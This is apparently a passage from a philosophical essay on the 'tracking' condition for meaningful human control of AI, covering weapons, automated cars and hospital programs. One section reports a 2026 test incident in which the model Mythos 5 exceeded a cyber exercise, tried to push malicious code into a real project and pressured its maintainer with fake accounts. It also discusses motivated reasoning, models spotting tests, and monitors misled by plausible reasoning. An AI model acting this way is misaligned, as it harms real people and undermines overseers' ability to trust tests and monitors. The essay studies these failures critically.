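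The example assumes that the reasons to be tracked are good reasons. If they are motives, the thermostat tracks them quite well, because Wood wanted to feel comfortable and was not thinking about his colleague. But on the interpretation that Veluwenkamp recommends, tracking good reasons would be neither necessary nor sufficient for control, because the thermostat is controlled without tracking them and the weapon with the camera tracks them even though no one controls it.

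Wood looks for control in the decisions people make before they launch a weapon. His main example is an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are in bed but enemy tanks are still in the field. She can also limit its range and flying time, and require several sensors to agree before it fires. These choices limit the weapon to doing something close to what she wants. Wood calls such a system "will-extending". Borrowing a distinction from Sean Welsh, he says that people need to be in the "policy loop", where someone sets the rules, but need not be in the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them.

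This explains what was wrong with the weapon with the camera. Suppose the commander had chosen it herself, tested the camera, and given it the rule "fire only if there are no children" because that was how she wanted to fight. The weapon would have the same parts and do the same thing in all four situations. But if she had wanted a different rule, she would have given it one, and most people would say that she controlled it at least until the launch. The two cases differ in how the weapon got its rule, and we can't see that difference by comparing its behaviour with the reasons at the time of the strike.

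This reply is limited because, if she changes her mind after the launch, the weapon still fires at a building she now wants to spare. Wood accepts that users can change the settings only up to a point of no return, and he compares such weapons to grenades. A soldier who throws a grenade controls it even though he can't control where each fragment lands. Wood says we never fully control outcomes, only the actions and processes we set in motion.

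The comparison is convincing for a mission that lasts an hour, but less so for a weapon that patrols for a month, because much can happen in that time to change what its commander has reason to do. Wood is aware of this, so he wants narrow limits on the time and place of a mission and excludes weapons that go on learning in the field. These constraints keep the weapon under control mostly by leaving little opportunity for the commander's reasons to change, so the weapon has less to track.

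Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had discussed a similar proposal by Roorda, who argued that NATO's procedures for choosing targets would keep autonomous weapons under sufficient control. They doubted whether real commanders would understand the weapons well enough. Before each use, a general would have to consider, for example, whether civilians might be nearby, whether the enemy could tamper with the software, and whether her staff could switch the weapon off at once. Wood also makes competence a condition of control, so the disagreement is largely about how often commanders will be competent.

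### Tracking and value alignment

If control depends on how people can influence a system, tracking looks like value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. Kozlovski says that tracking can be understood as a form of the alignment problem, which a system solves when it can identify the relevant reasons, assess how much they matter and respond appropriately. None of these steps requires a human to be able to affect what the system does.

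*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats control and alignment as separate problems. In one of its scenarios, people can control a powerful AI system that does not share their values, so they can correct it if it misbehaves. In another, they have lost control of the system, but it still behaves in line with their goals. The paper describes alignment as a failsafe in case people lose control. If Kozlovski is right about tracking, the system in the second scenario tracks human reasons while no human controls it.

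Tracking and control do overlap. Nyholm describes a common view that AI systems which share our values are to some extent under our control, and his list of the aspects of control begins with whether a thing "aligns with, or tracks, one's values, wishes, or instructions". The list also includes whether one understands the thing, can monitor it, can intervene in what it does, and can change or stop it. The commander may understand the weapon with the camera and watch it through binoculars, but she can't intervene in what it does, change it or switch it off. On Nyholm's view control comes in degrees and several people may share it, so he could say that she has a little. Even that seems generous, because nothing she thinks or does affects the weapon.

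Tracking might still differ from alignment in whose values count. *Human-controllable AI* warns that meaningful human control does not guarantee value alignment, since a system under such control may still be harmful. One example is the commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack. If tracking concerns motives, her weapon tracks her reasons but is not aligned with good values. It is still aligned with her wishes, so the difference is only between alignment with one person's wishes and alignment with what is right. The 2018 definition also requires people to be able to demonstrate and verify that a system responds to reasons. That would help them decide whether to trust the system, but someone can verify what a machine will do without having any power over it.

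Taken alone, then, tracking adds little to value alignment. It adds more when a person already has some control over the system, because it extends that control to the many decisions she has no time to make. Suppose the commander could stop a patrolling weapon by radio, but it did not track her reasons between her commands. She would have to watch it constantly, ready to stop it. If it did track her reasons, she could sleep and still have control of it, because she could overrule it in the morning.

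Tracking matters for a different reason when that control is missing. In a 1960 passage that Nyholm quotes, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if we use a machine whose operation we cannot effectively interfere with, we had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one we really desire. When the commander wants revenge and there are children in the building, most people would rather she had the weapon with the camera, because she cannot make that weapon fire.

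## How could anyone tell whether a system responds to reasons or to something that goes with them?

Anyone who relies on a weapon they can't stop needs to know beforehand what it responds to. The weapon with the camera is worth having only if it detects children, rather than small figures or bright clothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the relevant human reasons, so a system that responds to reasons still fails their condition if nobody can show that it does. Their subjunctive conditionals suggest a procedure for showing this, though they don't set one out.

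### Changing one thing at a time

A tester can check a conditional such as "if there were no children, the car would not slow down" by creating the situation it describes, which may never arise by itself. She sets up two situations that differ, as far as possible, only in the morally relevant feature, and checks whether the system behaves differently. Then she keeps that feature the same, changes things that usually accompany it, and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

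Watching the school-zone car on weekday mornings for a year would hardly show whether it responds to the children or to the mark on its map, because the two nearly always occur together. Trials on the day of the school fair and on a public holiday would show which it responds to, because on those days only one of the two is present.

Programs are easier to test in this way than people. Engineers can often save a copy of a program at a particular moment, then run it with the original input and again with one item changed. Nobody can take a driver back to yesterday morning and see what she would do without the children in the street.

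It is hard to change a reason while holding everything else fixed. Children are shorter and lighter than most adults, so a tester who removes the children from a building also removes the short, light people. If the weapon then fires, it may have been responding to height. She can check this with a short soldier and a tall fourteen-year-old, but only if she already suspects height. She also has to know which reasons the condition is about. She should change the commander's mind if it concerns motives, or who is in the building if it concerns good reasons, and keep the other the same.

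### Wolves, huskies and tanks

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) illustrate the problem with a program that sorts photographs of wolves and huskies. They say it "unfailingly" classified new pictures but turned out to rely only on the background, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. The example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which reports that the program did make mistakes. The researchers had also made it faulty on purpose, which the 2018 account does not mention.

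Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a program on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the program labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow, or a light patch at the bottom, and a husky otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the program had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky.

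Those two pictures are a small version of the intervention test, since they separate the animal from its usual background. Even so, ten of the 27 students trusted the program to work in the real world, and only 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The researchers then showed the same pictures with explanations that marked the parts of each image the prediction depended on. After that, three students trusted the program and 25 mentioned snow.

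Because the researchers planted the fault, the experiment doesn't show how often such faults arise by accident. But Ribeiro and colleagues also describe one that nobody planted. A program learned to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, using a well-known collection of posts from internet discussion groups. It correctly classified 94.0 per cent of unseen posts from the same collection, but only 57.3 per cent of web pages split equally between the two subjects, which is little better than chance. The posts contained clues, such as authors' names and header lines, that were useless elsewhere. When the researchers removed many of these clues and retrained the program, its score fell to 88.6 per cent on the posts but rose to 69.0 per cent on the web pages. Someone choosing between the two programs by their scores on the original posts would therefore have picked the one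 that did worse on the web pages.

The 2018 paper also mentions a program that "allegedly" confused enemy and friendly tanks because of the weather in its training photographs. This program probably never existed. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects contradictory versions of the story going back to 1992. Depending on the version, the program learned to recognise clouds, the angle of the shadows or the way the film was developed. The versions also disagree about whether it was separating tanks from empty forest or American tanks from Russian ones. The essay finds no original report and traces the story to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s. *Detecting Tanks* points out that the version printed in 1992 already introduces the story as a "legend".

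### A model that went on attacking

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the developer who maintained it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

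In its reasoning during the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. A possible excuse is that it was responsive to the reason against harming people but didn't realize that its targets were real. In that case, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its record of the work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its code, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications. Some indicated that the developer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and others that the attack was out of bounds or would have real consequences. The model then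 continued from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the outside world so that the model's actions could not affect anyone. In separate trials, the researchers instead asked the model questions about the developer. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. With about four clarifications, on average, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and fell outside the exercise. Yet it still attacked, or prepared a further attack, in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since three models showed a clear gap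 between answers and behaviour when the researchers asked only whether the developer was real.

In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this looks like receptivity without reactivity. Mythos 5 resembles the agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help but stays indoors. But the agoraphobic recognises the reason while failing to act on it, whereas Mythos 5 gave its answers in separate trials, when asked. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which models attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

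This matters because Fischer and Ravizza test the process that actually produces an action. If a language model answers direct questions by one process and pursues long tasks by another, the process behind the attack may not have been receptive to the reason at all. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may carry over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks, though they had too little information about the training to check.

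The researchers also added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 attacked anyway in three of 25 runs and stopped in the other 22. The researchers found the three attacks concerning, although they note that such instructions would often come from the user or the system's operator rather than from a summary. The summary already contained the facts about the developer, so the new section mainly added an order. The model's behaviour evidently depended far more on that order than on the reason behind it.

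It is therefore debatable whether Mythos 5 has the reactivity that Fischer and Ravizza require. They ask for only one possible situation in which the agent does otherwise for a sufficient reason, and someone could argue that an order not to attack is such a reason. Under Nozick's stricter conditionals, the model did not track the reason against attacking, because that reason was present in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications and the model attacked in every one.

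### The reasons a model gives

Testers can also ask a language model why it did something, which they could not do with the program that sorted wolves from huskies. The answers are useful only if the stated reasons are the ones that caused the behaviour.

When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the developer was real, it often argued that the developer was part of the exercise. The researchers identified 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid. In the most common one, the model pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the developer's project and inferred that the developer must be an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. In another, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial environment, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the developer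 was not a real person, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Other models produced such arguments too, but less often.

Some of the clarifications test these arguments by removing details that Mythos 5 had cited in support of its conclusion. If it had attacked because of those details, it should have attacked less often without them. It did not attack less often, though it could still have cited other details that remained.

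In a further experiment, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the developer again after each turn of the attack, in the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. The longer the attack had lasted, the more often the model answered that the developer was simulated, though nothing it had discovered justified the change. Another model reviewed the results of Mythos 5's actions without seeing its reasoning. It judged that the results counted against any link between the developer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and in favour of a link in one. Mythos 5's stated reasons therefore changed as the attack progressed, mostly in the opposite direction from the evidence.

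This is good evidence that the arguments did not lead the model to attack, but it doesn't establish what did. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded whatever conclusions helped the model finish its tasks. They call their evidence for this indirect and acknowledge that much of their analysis relies on the models' own reasoning and answers. Ribeiro and colleagues' method avoids that weakness because it alters the input and records how the prediction changes, without asking the program anything.

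Misleading reasons also make it harder to meet the demand that people be able to verify tracking. Companies use automated monitors to check a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in a similar incident at the company, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

### Behaviour under test

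In the husky experiment, every training photograph of a wolf had snow in it. Whenever testers observe a model, there may likewise be signs that it is being tested. A model could respond to those signs by behaving well, pass every test, and still harm people in ordinary use.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried eight models on 100 simulated security exercises. They counted how often each model attempted to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also examined the models' reasoning for the main reason why they held back when they did:

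| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |

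Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked, but their reasoning suggests that only Opus 5.5 held back because of the people it might harm, while GPT-5.5 held back mostly because the attack looked difficult. The obvious next trial is to remove the obstacles while leaving the reason against attacking in place. The researchers expect that models in GPT-5.5's position might then attack more often. UK AISI similarly worries that its sabotage tests might miss a sophisticated model that sabotages its users' work only when confident of success.

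The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but their reasoning also mentioned far more often that someone might be testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned this in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are merely better at recognising a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

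A model can also recognise that its surroundings are fake. In 89 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that its tool results were fabricated. Nobody can safely test a weapon by putting real children in front of it, so testers have to simulate the morally relevant feature. A system that tracked the facts perfectly would notice that no one was in danger. GPT-6 Astra's attacks still went against its instructions, but they are weak evidence of what it would do to a real person. The researchers therefore left it out of their main analysis of the July incident. Mythos 5 is a clearer case, since only 9 per cent of its replays included reasoning about whether the tool results were simulated, and the developer in the original incident was real.

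Failures are therefore more informative than successes. A model has failed to track the reason against attacking if it has the relevant facts, shows no sign in its reasoning that it takes them to be fictional, and attacks anyway. A model that holds back may be responding to that reason, or it may be responding to an order, an obstacle or signs of a test.

### A threshold of reliability

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that nobody needs certainty, since they ask only for "a reasonable threshold" of reliability. Armies judge officers partly by their conduct in exercises, even though the officers know they are being watched. If tracking is only covariation, a system that perfectly imitated responsiveness to reasons in every situation would be tracking them, even if no machine can act for a reason. Testers would then need to worry only about imitations that fail in some situations.

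Testing can quantify that worry. Opus 5.5 attempted no deliveries in 300 runs. If its true rate were one in a hundred, the probability of 300 runs without an attempt would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so a rate that high is unlikely. The assurance is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because the runs repeated 100 scenarios three times each and are not fully independent, but it would still be good enough for many purposes.

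But this calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the system will meet. The program that sorted religious messages would have passed a threshold of 90 per cent on the discussion posts but was nearly useless on web pages. If Opus 5.5 held back because it recognised a test, its 300 clean runs don't show what it will do when it doesn't recognise one.

The 2018 paper partly anticipates this problem. A program that tracks wolves must classify animals correctly "in a great variety of possible worlds", including ones with snow and ones with green vegetation. A defender can insist that the threshold apply separately to situations in which a reason and the features that usually accompany it do not occur together. Without that requirement, the score depends on how many such situations the tester includes. A weapon that could not detect children at all would make the right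 decision in 99 per cent of trials if only one building in a hundred had children in it.

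## Is the condition definite enough to say when a system meets it?

To choose a fair set of trials, a tester has to know which reasons matter for a system and how often it may fail to respond to them. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the *relevant* human moral reasons, but it doesn't specify which reasons are relevant or how much response is enough.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that meaningful human control is "context- and norm-dependent", because it depends on which reasons are relevant, whose they are and how much responsiveness is sufficient. Their guideline for designers requires only that a system track the relevant reasons "in a sufficient number of occasions". They explain that an automated car need not be able to follow the laws of war, and that a robot in a hospital should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. They give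 no figure for how responsive either robot should be.

The word "reason" can also mean different things, even within one paper. In the summary of *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) describe reasons as values, intentions and expectations that justify actions. Later they define reasons as normative reasons or facts, and set motives aside. A passenger's intention to reach the office by nine fits the summary's description, but it is hard to say whether it fits the later definition.

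The usual defence is that an open condition can serve many fields. Kozlovski notes that people have applied the theory to surgical robots, medical diagnosis, smart homes, cars and military drones, and no single list of reasons would suit them all. The law of negligence is similarly open, since it requires reasonable care from surgeons and lorry drivers without saying in advance what either must do. But courts have spent a long time deciding what counts as reasonable care, and lawyers can look up their decisions. The tracking condition has no comparable body of rulings, so each design team has to interpret it for itself.

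### One cyclist, two lists

The openness becomes a serious fault if people can decide which reasons were relevant after seeing what a system did. Almost every machine responds to something, so someone who picks the reasons afterwards can usually find a human reason that fits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come close to doing this with the unlawful commander, whose wrong reasons they count as the relevant ones.

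A case from ordinary driving shows how much depends on the list. Suryana and colleagues showed 18 experts on automated vehicles a video and described the situation. A passenger has an important meeting, and her car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty. In the real incident that inspired the example, a Tesla driving itself stayed behind the cyclist for a long time.

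Imagine two cars in this position. The cautious car stays behind the cyclist because of the yellow lines, and would overtake if they were broken and the road was clear. The flexible car overtakes whenever the opposite lane is clear for long enough, regardless of the lines, and stays back if a lorry is coming. Each car's behaviour varies systematically with something people care about.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want an automated car always to comply with *all* the rules of traffic. The cautious car therefore tracks the reasons on their list, and the flexible car does not. But *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026), which also starts from the tracking condition, reports that a clear majority of experts would have the car overtake despite the lines. Its list puts avoiding physical harm first and weighs legality against comfort, efficiency and other considerations. The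 flexible car does what the reasons on that list support, while the cautious car does not respond to the cyclist's discomfort at having a car behind her. The two lists therefore lead to opposite verdicts, although nobody disputes how either car behaves or would behave.

If a manufacturer could choose between the lists after a collision, it could defend either car. The choice of list can also decide the verdict when all the reasons belong to one driver. Mecacci gives an example, repeated by Baum and colleagues, of a car that responds perfectly to reasons to slow down, merge or give way, but not to its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The car meets the condition only if the list leaves out her plan.

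Defenders can answer that the list of relevant people and their reasons has to come first. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tell designers to begin by identifying them, and a manufacturer that had published its list before the collision could not switch to another one afterwards. This is a good answer to the charge that the condition excludes nothing, but it leaves open how closely a system must follow the list.

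### How much is sufficient?

The 2026 test by Suryana and colleagues shows how hard it can be to decide whether a system meets the condition. They gave the cyclist problem to three versions of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, although newer models were already available. Without a list of reasons, every version stayed behind the cyclist in all 30 runs. When the researchers added 13 categories of reasons drawn from expert interviews, the largest version overtook in 20 of 30 runs. It overtook in all 30 when they also told it to reason step by step or to explore the two options separately.

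They then took the largest version, with the list and the instruction to explore both options, and varied the situation while a vehicle approached in the opposite lane. From the results they estimated how much each change affected the chance of overtaking:

| Change to the starting situation | Estimated chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| No change | 12.4% |
| Oncoming vehicle 8.5 seconds from collision instead of 1.7 | 74.3% |
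| Another vehicle waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds spent behind the cyclist instead of 12 | 11.9% |
| Model must keep its explanation to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The model responded strongly to the safety gap and to the vehicle behind. The time it had spent behind the cyclist made no significant difference, although the researchers had included it because being followed for long makes cyclists uncomfortable. A hurried passenger made the model less likely to overtake, which surprised the researchers. They conclude, fairly, that the model responds to reasons unevenly. But a system either meets the tracking condition or doesn't, and the condition includes no standard for deciding whether responding as expected to two of four considerations is enough.

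The limit on the length of the explanation had a larger effect than any feature of the road, though it isn't a reason to overtake or to stay back. The model might pass if sufficiency only means responding to enough of the right considerations, but it clearly fails if sufficiency also means not responding to irrelevant ones. The perfect score with 13 reasons is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose their set-up partly for how often it agreed with the experts.

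The hurried passenger shows how easily someone could defend the model after seeing its result. People in a hurry take risks they later regret, so one might argue that a good car *should* become more careful when its passenger is late, and that the model was tracking her deeper interest in arriving alive. The researchers do not argue this. They had expected urgency to favour overtaking and recorded the result as a surprise, so readers can see where the model departed from the list.

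### The bomb on the wagon

Fixing the list beforehand assumes that designers can write a good one. In his Delft doctoral dissertation, *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, Kuilman (2025) argues that they can't write a complete one. He made this argument earlier with three co-authors in Kuilman, Siebert and colleagues (2024), *How to gain control and influence algorithms*. He observes that theories of how to make AI follow human values repeatedly require designers to find the "relevant" reasons, as if someone had already worked out what those were.

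Kuilman takes one of his examples from Alan Turing. People may have a rule to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both appear together. Stopping then seems safest, but it may cause difficulty later. Turing concluded that it appears to be impossible to write rules for every eventuality, even for traffic lights.

The deeper support comes from the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described for programs that represent the world in logical statements. Suppose such a program has stored the statements that a box is red and that it is in the hall. When the program moves the box to the kitchen, it has to work out which of its statements are still true. Checking every statement after every action wastes a lot of computation, since moving a box rarely changes its colour. But if the program doesn't check, it will miss the change in colour when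 the box scrapes against wet paint.

Philosophers took this up as a general problem about how anything can tell what is relevant to what it is doing. Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out to save the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too, and the robot has not considered that the bomb will come out with it. Its designers build another robot that works out the consequences of its actions before acting. This one establishes that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes while the robot is still proving things about how often the wheels will turn.

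Kuilman thinks that designers face the same choice between considering too little and considering too much. They still face it when a system learns from examples instead of following rules, because people choose the examples, the features the system can detect and the goal. He mentions a navigation system that sent drivers through wildfires in California, on a route that might have been excellent on any other day.

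The list a designer gets also depends on whom they ask. Five of the 13 categories in the 2025 interviews, including environmental responsibility and the need to warn drivers before handing back control, rest on the remarks of a single expert each. Suryana and colleagues invited 35 people and 18 agreed to take part, so a slightly different group might well have produced a different list. They also asked experts about cyclists and passengers, who might have given different lists themselves. Kuilman says that in practice "relevant" means what some group of people *thinks* is relevant, which may not be what is relevant.

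Kuilman's argument shows that any list of reasons will be incomplete, but a word can have a definite meaning even if nobody can list everything it applies to. Nobody can name every poison, including those chemists have yet to make, but "poisonous" is still a usable word. Similarly, it may be definite that fire is a reason to avoid a road, whether or not the designers thought of it. If so, the navigation system failed to track a relevant reason. The argument is a stronger objection to the demand that systems be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, because a team can show that its car responds to the reasons on its list, but not that the list includes every reason the car will encounter.

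### Letting people object

Kuilman's remedy is to let people contest what a system treats as relevant, while designers are building it and after it is in use. An objection must be able to change the system, and he describes three things designers might change. Suppose a cyclist complains that a car followed her closely for half a minute. The car may lack any record of how long it has been following someone, a fault in what Kuilman calls its *context*. The car's goal, or *telos*, may be wrong if it aims only to avoid collisions and fines. Or the car may have the right information and goal but be unable to pick out the pattern that connects them, a problem of *saliency*. Often nobody can tell at first which of these is the problem, and more than one may be.

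He wants a designer to make the diagnosis, because a program that did it automatically would have to determine what was relevant to the complaint and would run into the frame problem again. He also wants designers to record such conflicts, so that the people who inherit the system understand why it works as it does.

This is sensible advice for improving a system, but it makes it harder to say whether the system meets the condition. Suppose the cyclist complains in February and the designers add her discomfort to the list in March. If the relevant reasons are those that really count, the car was failing to track one of them in January. If they are the reasons on the current list, the car met the condition in January, but an identical car without the update would fail it in April. The first answer is better, since the cyclist was just as uncomfortable before anyone wrote it down. But it means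 nobody could have known in January whether the car met the condition.

Contestation also works only for people who can object. A cyclist can write to the manufacturer, but someone killed by an autonomous weapon cannot, so others would have to object for her. A procedure for hearing objections does not settle which of them should prevail. The driver waiting behind the car may complain that it never overtakes, while a second cyclist complains that it overtook her. Kuilman accepts that some conflicts may have no solution that accommodates everyone's reasons.

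### Law or the clarinet

Even if everyone agreed on a complete list of the relevant reasons, the list might not determine what a system should do. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*. It occurs when the reasons for two options make neither option better but do not make them equally good either.

His main example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone has to choose between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist, and she can't reverse her choice. She has good reasons for each. Suppose that, all things considered, neither career is better than the other. Raz doesn't conclude that they are equally good and that she may as well toss a coin, because he thinks nobody could seriously believe that they have *exactly* the same value.

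A slight improvement to one of the options shows why. Suppose the law firm offers her another 500 euros a year. Call the original law career L, the improved one L+, and the clarinet career C:

1. L+ is better than L, because it is the same career with more money.
2. If L and C were equally good, L+ would therefore be better than C.
3. But L+ is not better than C, since 500 euros a year does not settle whether she should be a lawyer or a musician.
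4. So L and C are not equally good.

If her options were really tied, as two jobs at the firm that were alike in every respect would be, an extra 500 euros for one of them would decide the matter.

One can dispute the third step. L+ may be better than C, or C may have been better all along, and she just can't tell. Kozlovski mentions philosophers who explain such cases by the limits of our knowledge, and others who think that words like "better" are vague. If the only problem is ignorance, there is a right answer for a system to track, but no one can check whether the system has tracked it. Raz himself thinks the problem is that the standard of comparison doesn't fully settle how different considerations contribute to the value of a career.

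Reasons often settle a choice without anyone measuring them, so the lack of a unit of measurement is not the whole problem. Kozlovski points out that there is no unit of justice, but an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is still less just than one with fair quotas. Raz believes, however, that most of the time reason permits several options and requires none of them.

If he is right, systems that advise or act for people will often meet such cases. Kozlovski's examples include choosing a job candidate, approving a business loan and deciding which of two patients should receive an organ first. The cyclist case may be another, but the experts' disagreement does not prove it, since some of them could be wrong.

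### When more than one choice is acceptable

Suppose a hospital's program recommends giving a kidney to a young patient rather than to an older one with small children, and the reasons do not settle the choice. A system that tracks reasons would act if they favoured acting and would not act if they counted against it. Here they do neither on balance, so no single behaviour counts as tracking them, and recommending either patient would not show that the program does so.

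The natural repair is to weaken the condition, so that a system could count as tracking reasons as long as it never chooses an option when a better one is available. The program would then meet the condition whichever patient it recommended, but would fail if it gave the kidney to someone whose body was certain to reject it. The condition would still be definite about clear mistakes, which may be enough for many purposes.

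But a program could meet the weaker requirement while favouring the same kind of patient every time the reasons left the choice open. If it always chose the young, or always chose men, no single recommendation would be a mistake. Adding fairness across many patients to the list of reasons would make the program fail. Someone would have to look at the whole series of decisions to notice the bias, as with the AI secretary that turned away students one at a time.

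Underdetermination also makes it harder to interpret tests that change one reason at a time. In Raz's case, someone who responds well to reasons may turn down the law career with or without the extra 500 euros, so her unchanged choice does not show that she ignores money. Likewise, the model in the driving test may not have responded to the extra 12 seconds behind the cyclist because it was insensitive to her discomfort, or because 12 seconds were not enough to decide the choice. A much larger change would help distinguish these explanations, since even a devoted clarinettist might reconsider for a million euros a year. For changes in between, the tester needs to know how far the reasons leave the choice open, and people disagree about that.

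### Who makes the commitment?

Kozlovski describes two ways of choosing when reasons don't settle the choice, and leaves to future research whether either can be built into a system. He doesn't think ranking reasons on a scale or confining a system within moral limits solves the problem.

One way to make the condition definite is to adopt a more precise standard, which philosophers call *precisification*. It may be unclear whether Alex is balder than Bobby because "balder" could refer to the number of hairs or the area of bare scalp. Once we choose one of these meanings, the question has an answer. A hospital could similarly decide that the patient who benefits most is the one who gains the most years of life. The program would then have something definite to track, and anyone could check whether it did.

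The hospital's choice of standard is arbitrary, though, if the reasons supported other standards equally well. It also makes the program sensitive to tiny differences, because a patient expected to gain one more week of life now gets priority. Kozlovski makes a similar complaint about an imaginary program that advises an officer on how to deal with soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages. He finds it absurd that designers could give every consideration a precise weight and calculate the best response, because several responses may be reasonable and no calculation can reveal a best one. Still, if the hospital's board picks the standard openly and in advance, people have at least made the decision. The program then tracks their decision rather than reasons that existed before it.

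The other way comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that two options can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. When options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one, and her commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. The woman in Raz's example might commit herself to a life in music. She would then have most reason to become a clarinettist, though another woman in the same position could just as rationally have committed herself to law. Chang thinks people make themselves who they are through such choices.

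If a machine chose, it is hard to see who would be making the commitment. To make it, the machine would have to be able to stand behind an option, which is far more than covarying with someone's reasons. Even if it could, the new reason would be the machine's own. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to *human* reasons, so a machine that followed its own commitments would not meet it.

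The designers could commit themselves in advance, for instance to helping parents before other patients. But Chang's commitments shape the life of the person who makes them, and this one would mostly affect patients the designers never meet. It would be closer to a policy than to a personal commitment, and the patients could reasonably ask what entitled the designers to make it.

One option Kozlovski lists is for the system to detect when the reasons leave a choice open and refer that choice to a person. A doctor deciding about the kidney could then make the choice and answer for it. She would need to know that the reasons had not settled the matter, which an explanation mentioning only the chosen patient's age would hide. Kozlovski compares such an explanation to a meal planner's recommendation of a banana over a pear because bananas are creamy. Creaminess is a reason to choose the banana,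 but the explanation leaves out why the pear's sweetness counted for less.

Kozlovski acknowledges that if such cases are as common as Raz believes, a system that always referred the choice back to a person would be of little use. A hospital allocating a kidney may have time for a discussion. But if a car behind a cyclist asked its passenger whether to overtake, the empty stretch of road could be gone before she answered, and the car might have to ask again at the next cyclist.

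## Do more exact versions of the condition escape the objections?

A car can't consult its passenger every time it meets a cyclist, so it needs another way to choose between conflicting reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose one, partly because they worry that engineers told only to track "relevant" reasons will choose arbitrarily. Other researchers have tried to make the tracking condition more exact with stated moral limits or measurements, and two philosophers would rather talk about what they call control gaps. Critics can raise the same four objections to each proposal: that it confuses motives with good reasons, treats machines as agents, allows tracking without control, or is too vague to apply.

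### Near reasons and distant ones

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio start from John Michon's model, which divides a driver's task into three levels. The driver plans the trip at the strategic level, carries out manoeuvres such as overtaking at the tactical level, and steers and brakes at the operational level. They think this model makes it too easy to count as controlling an automated car, because someone who only chose the destination could qualify even if she had no idea what the car would do on the way.

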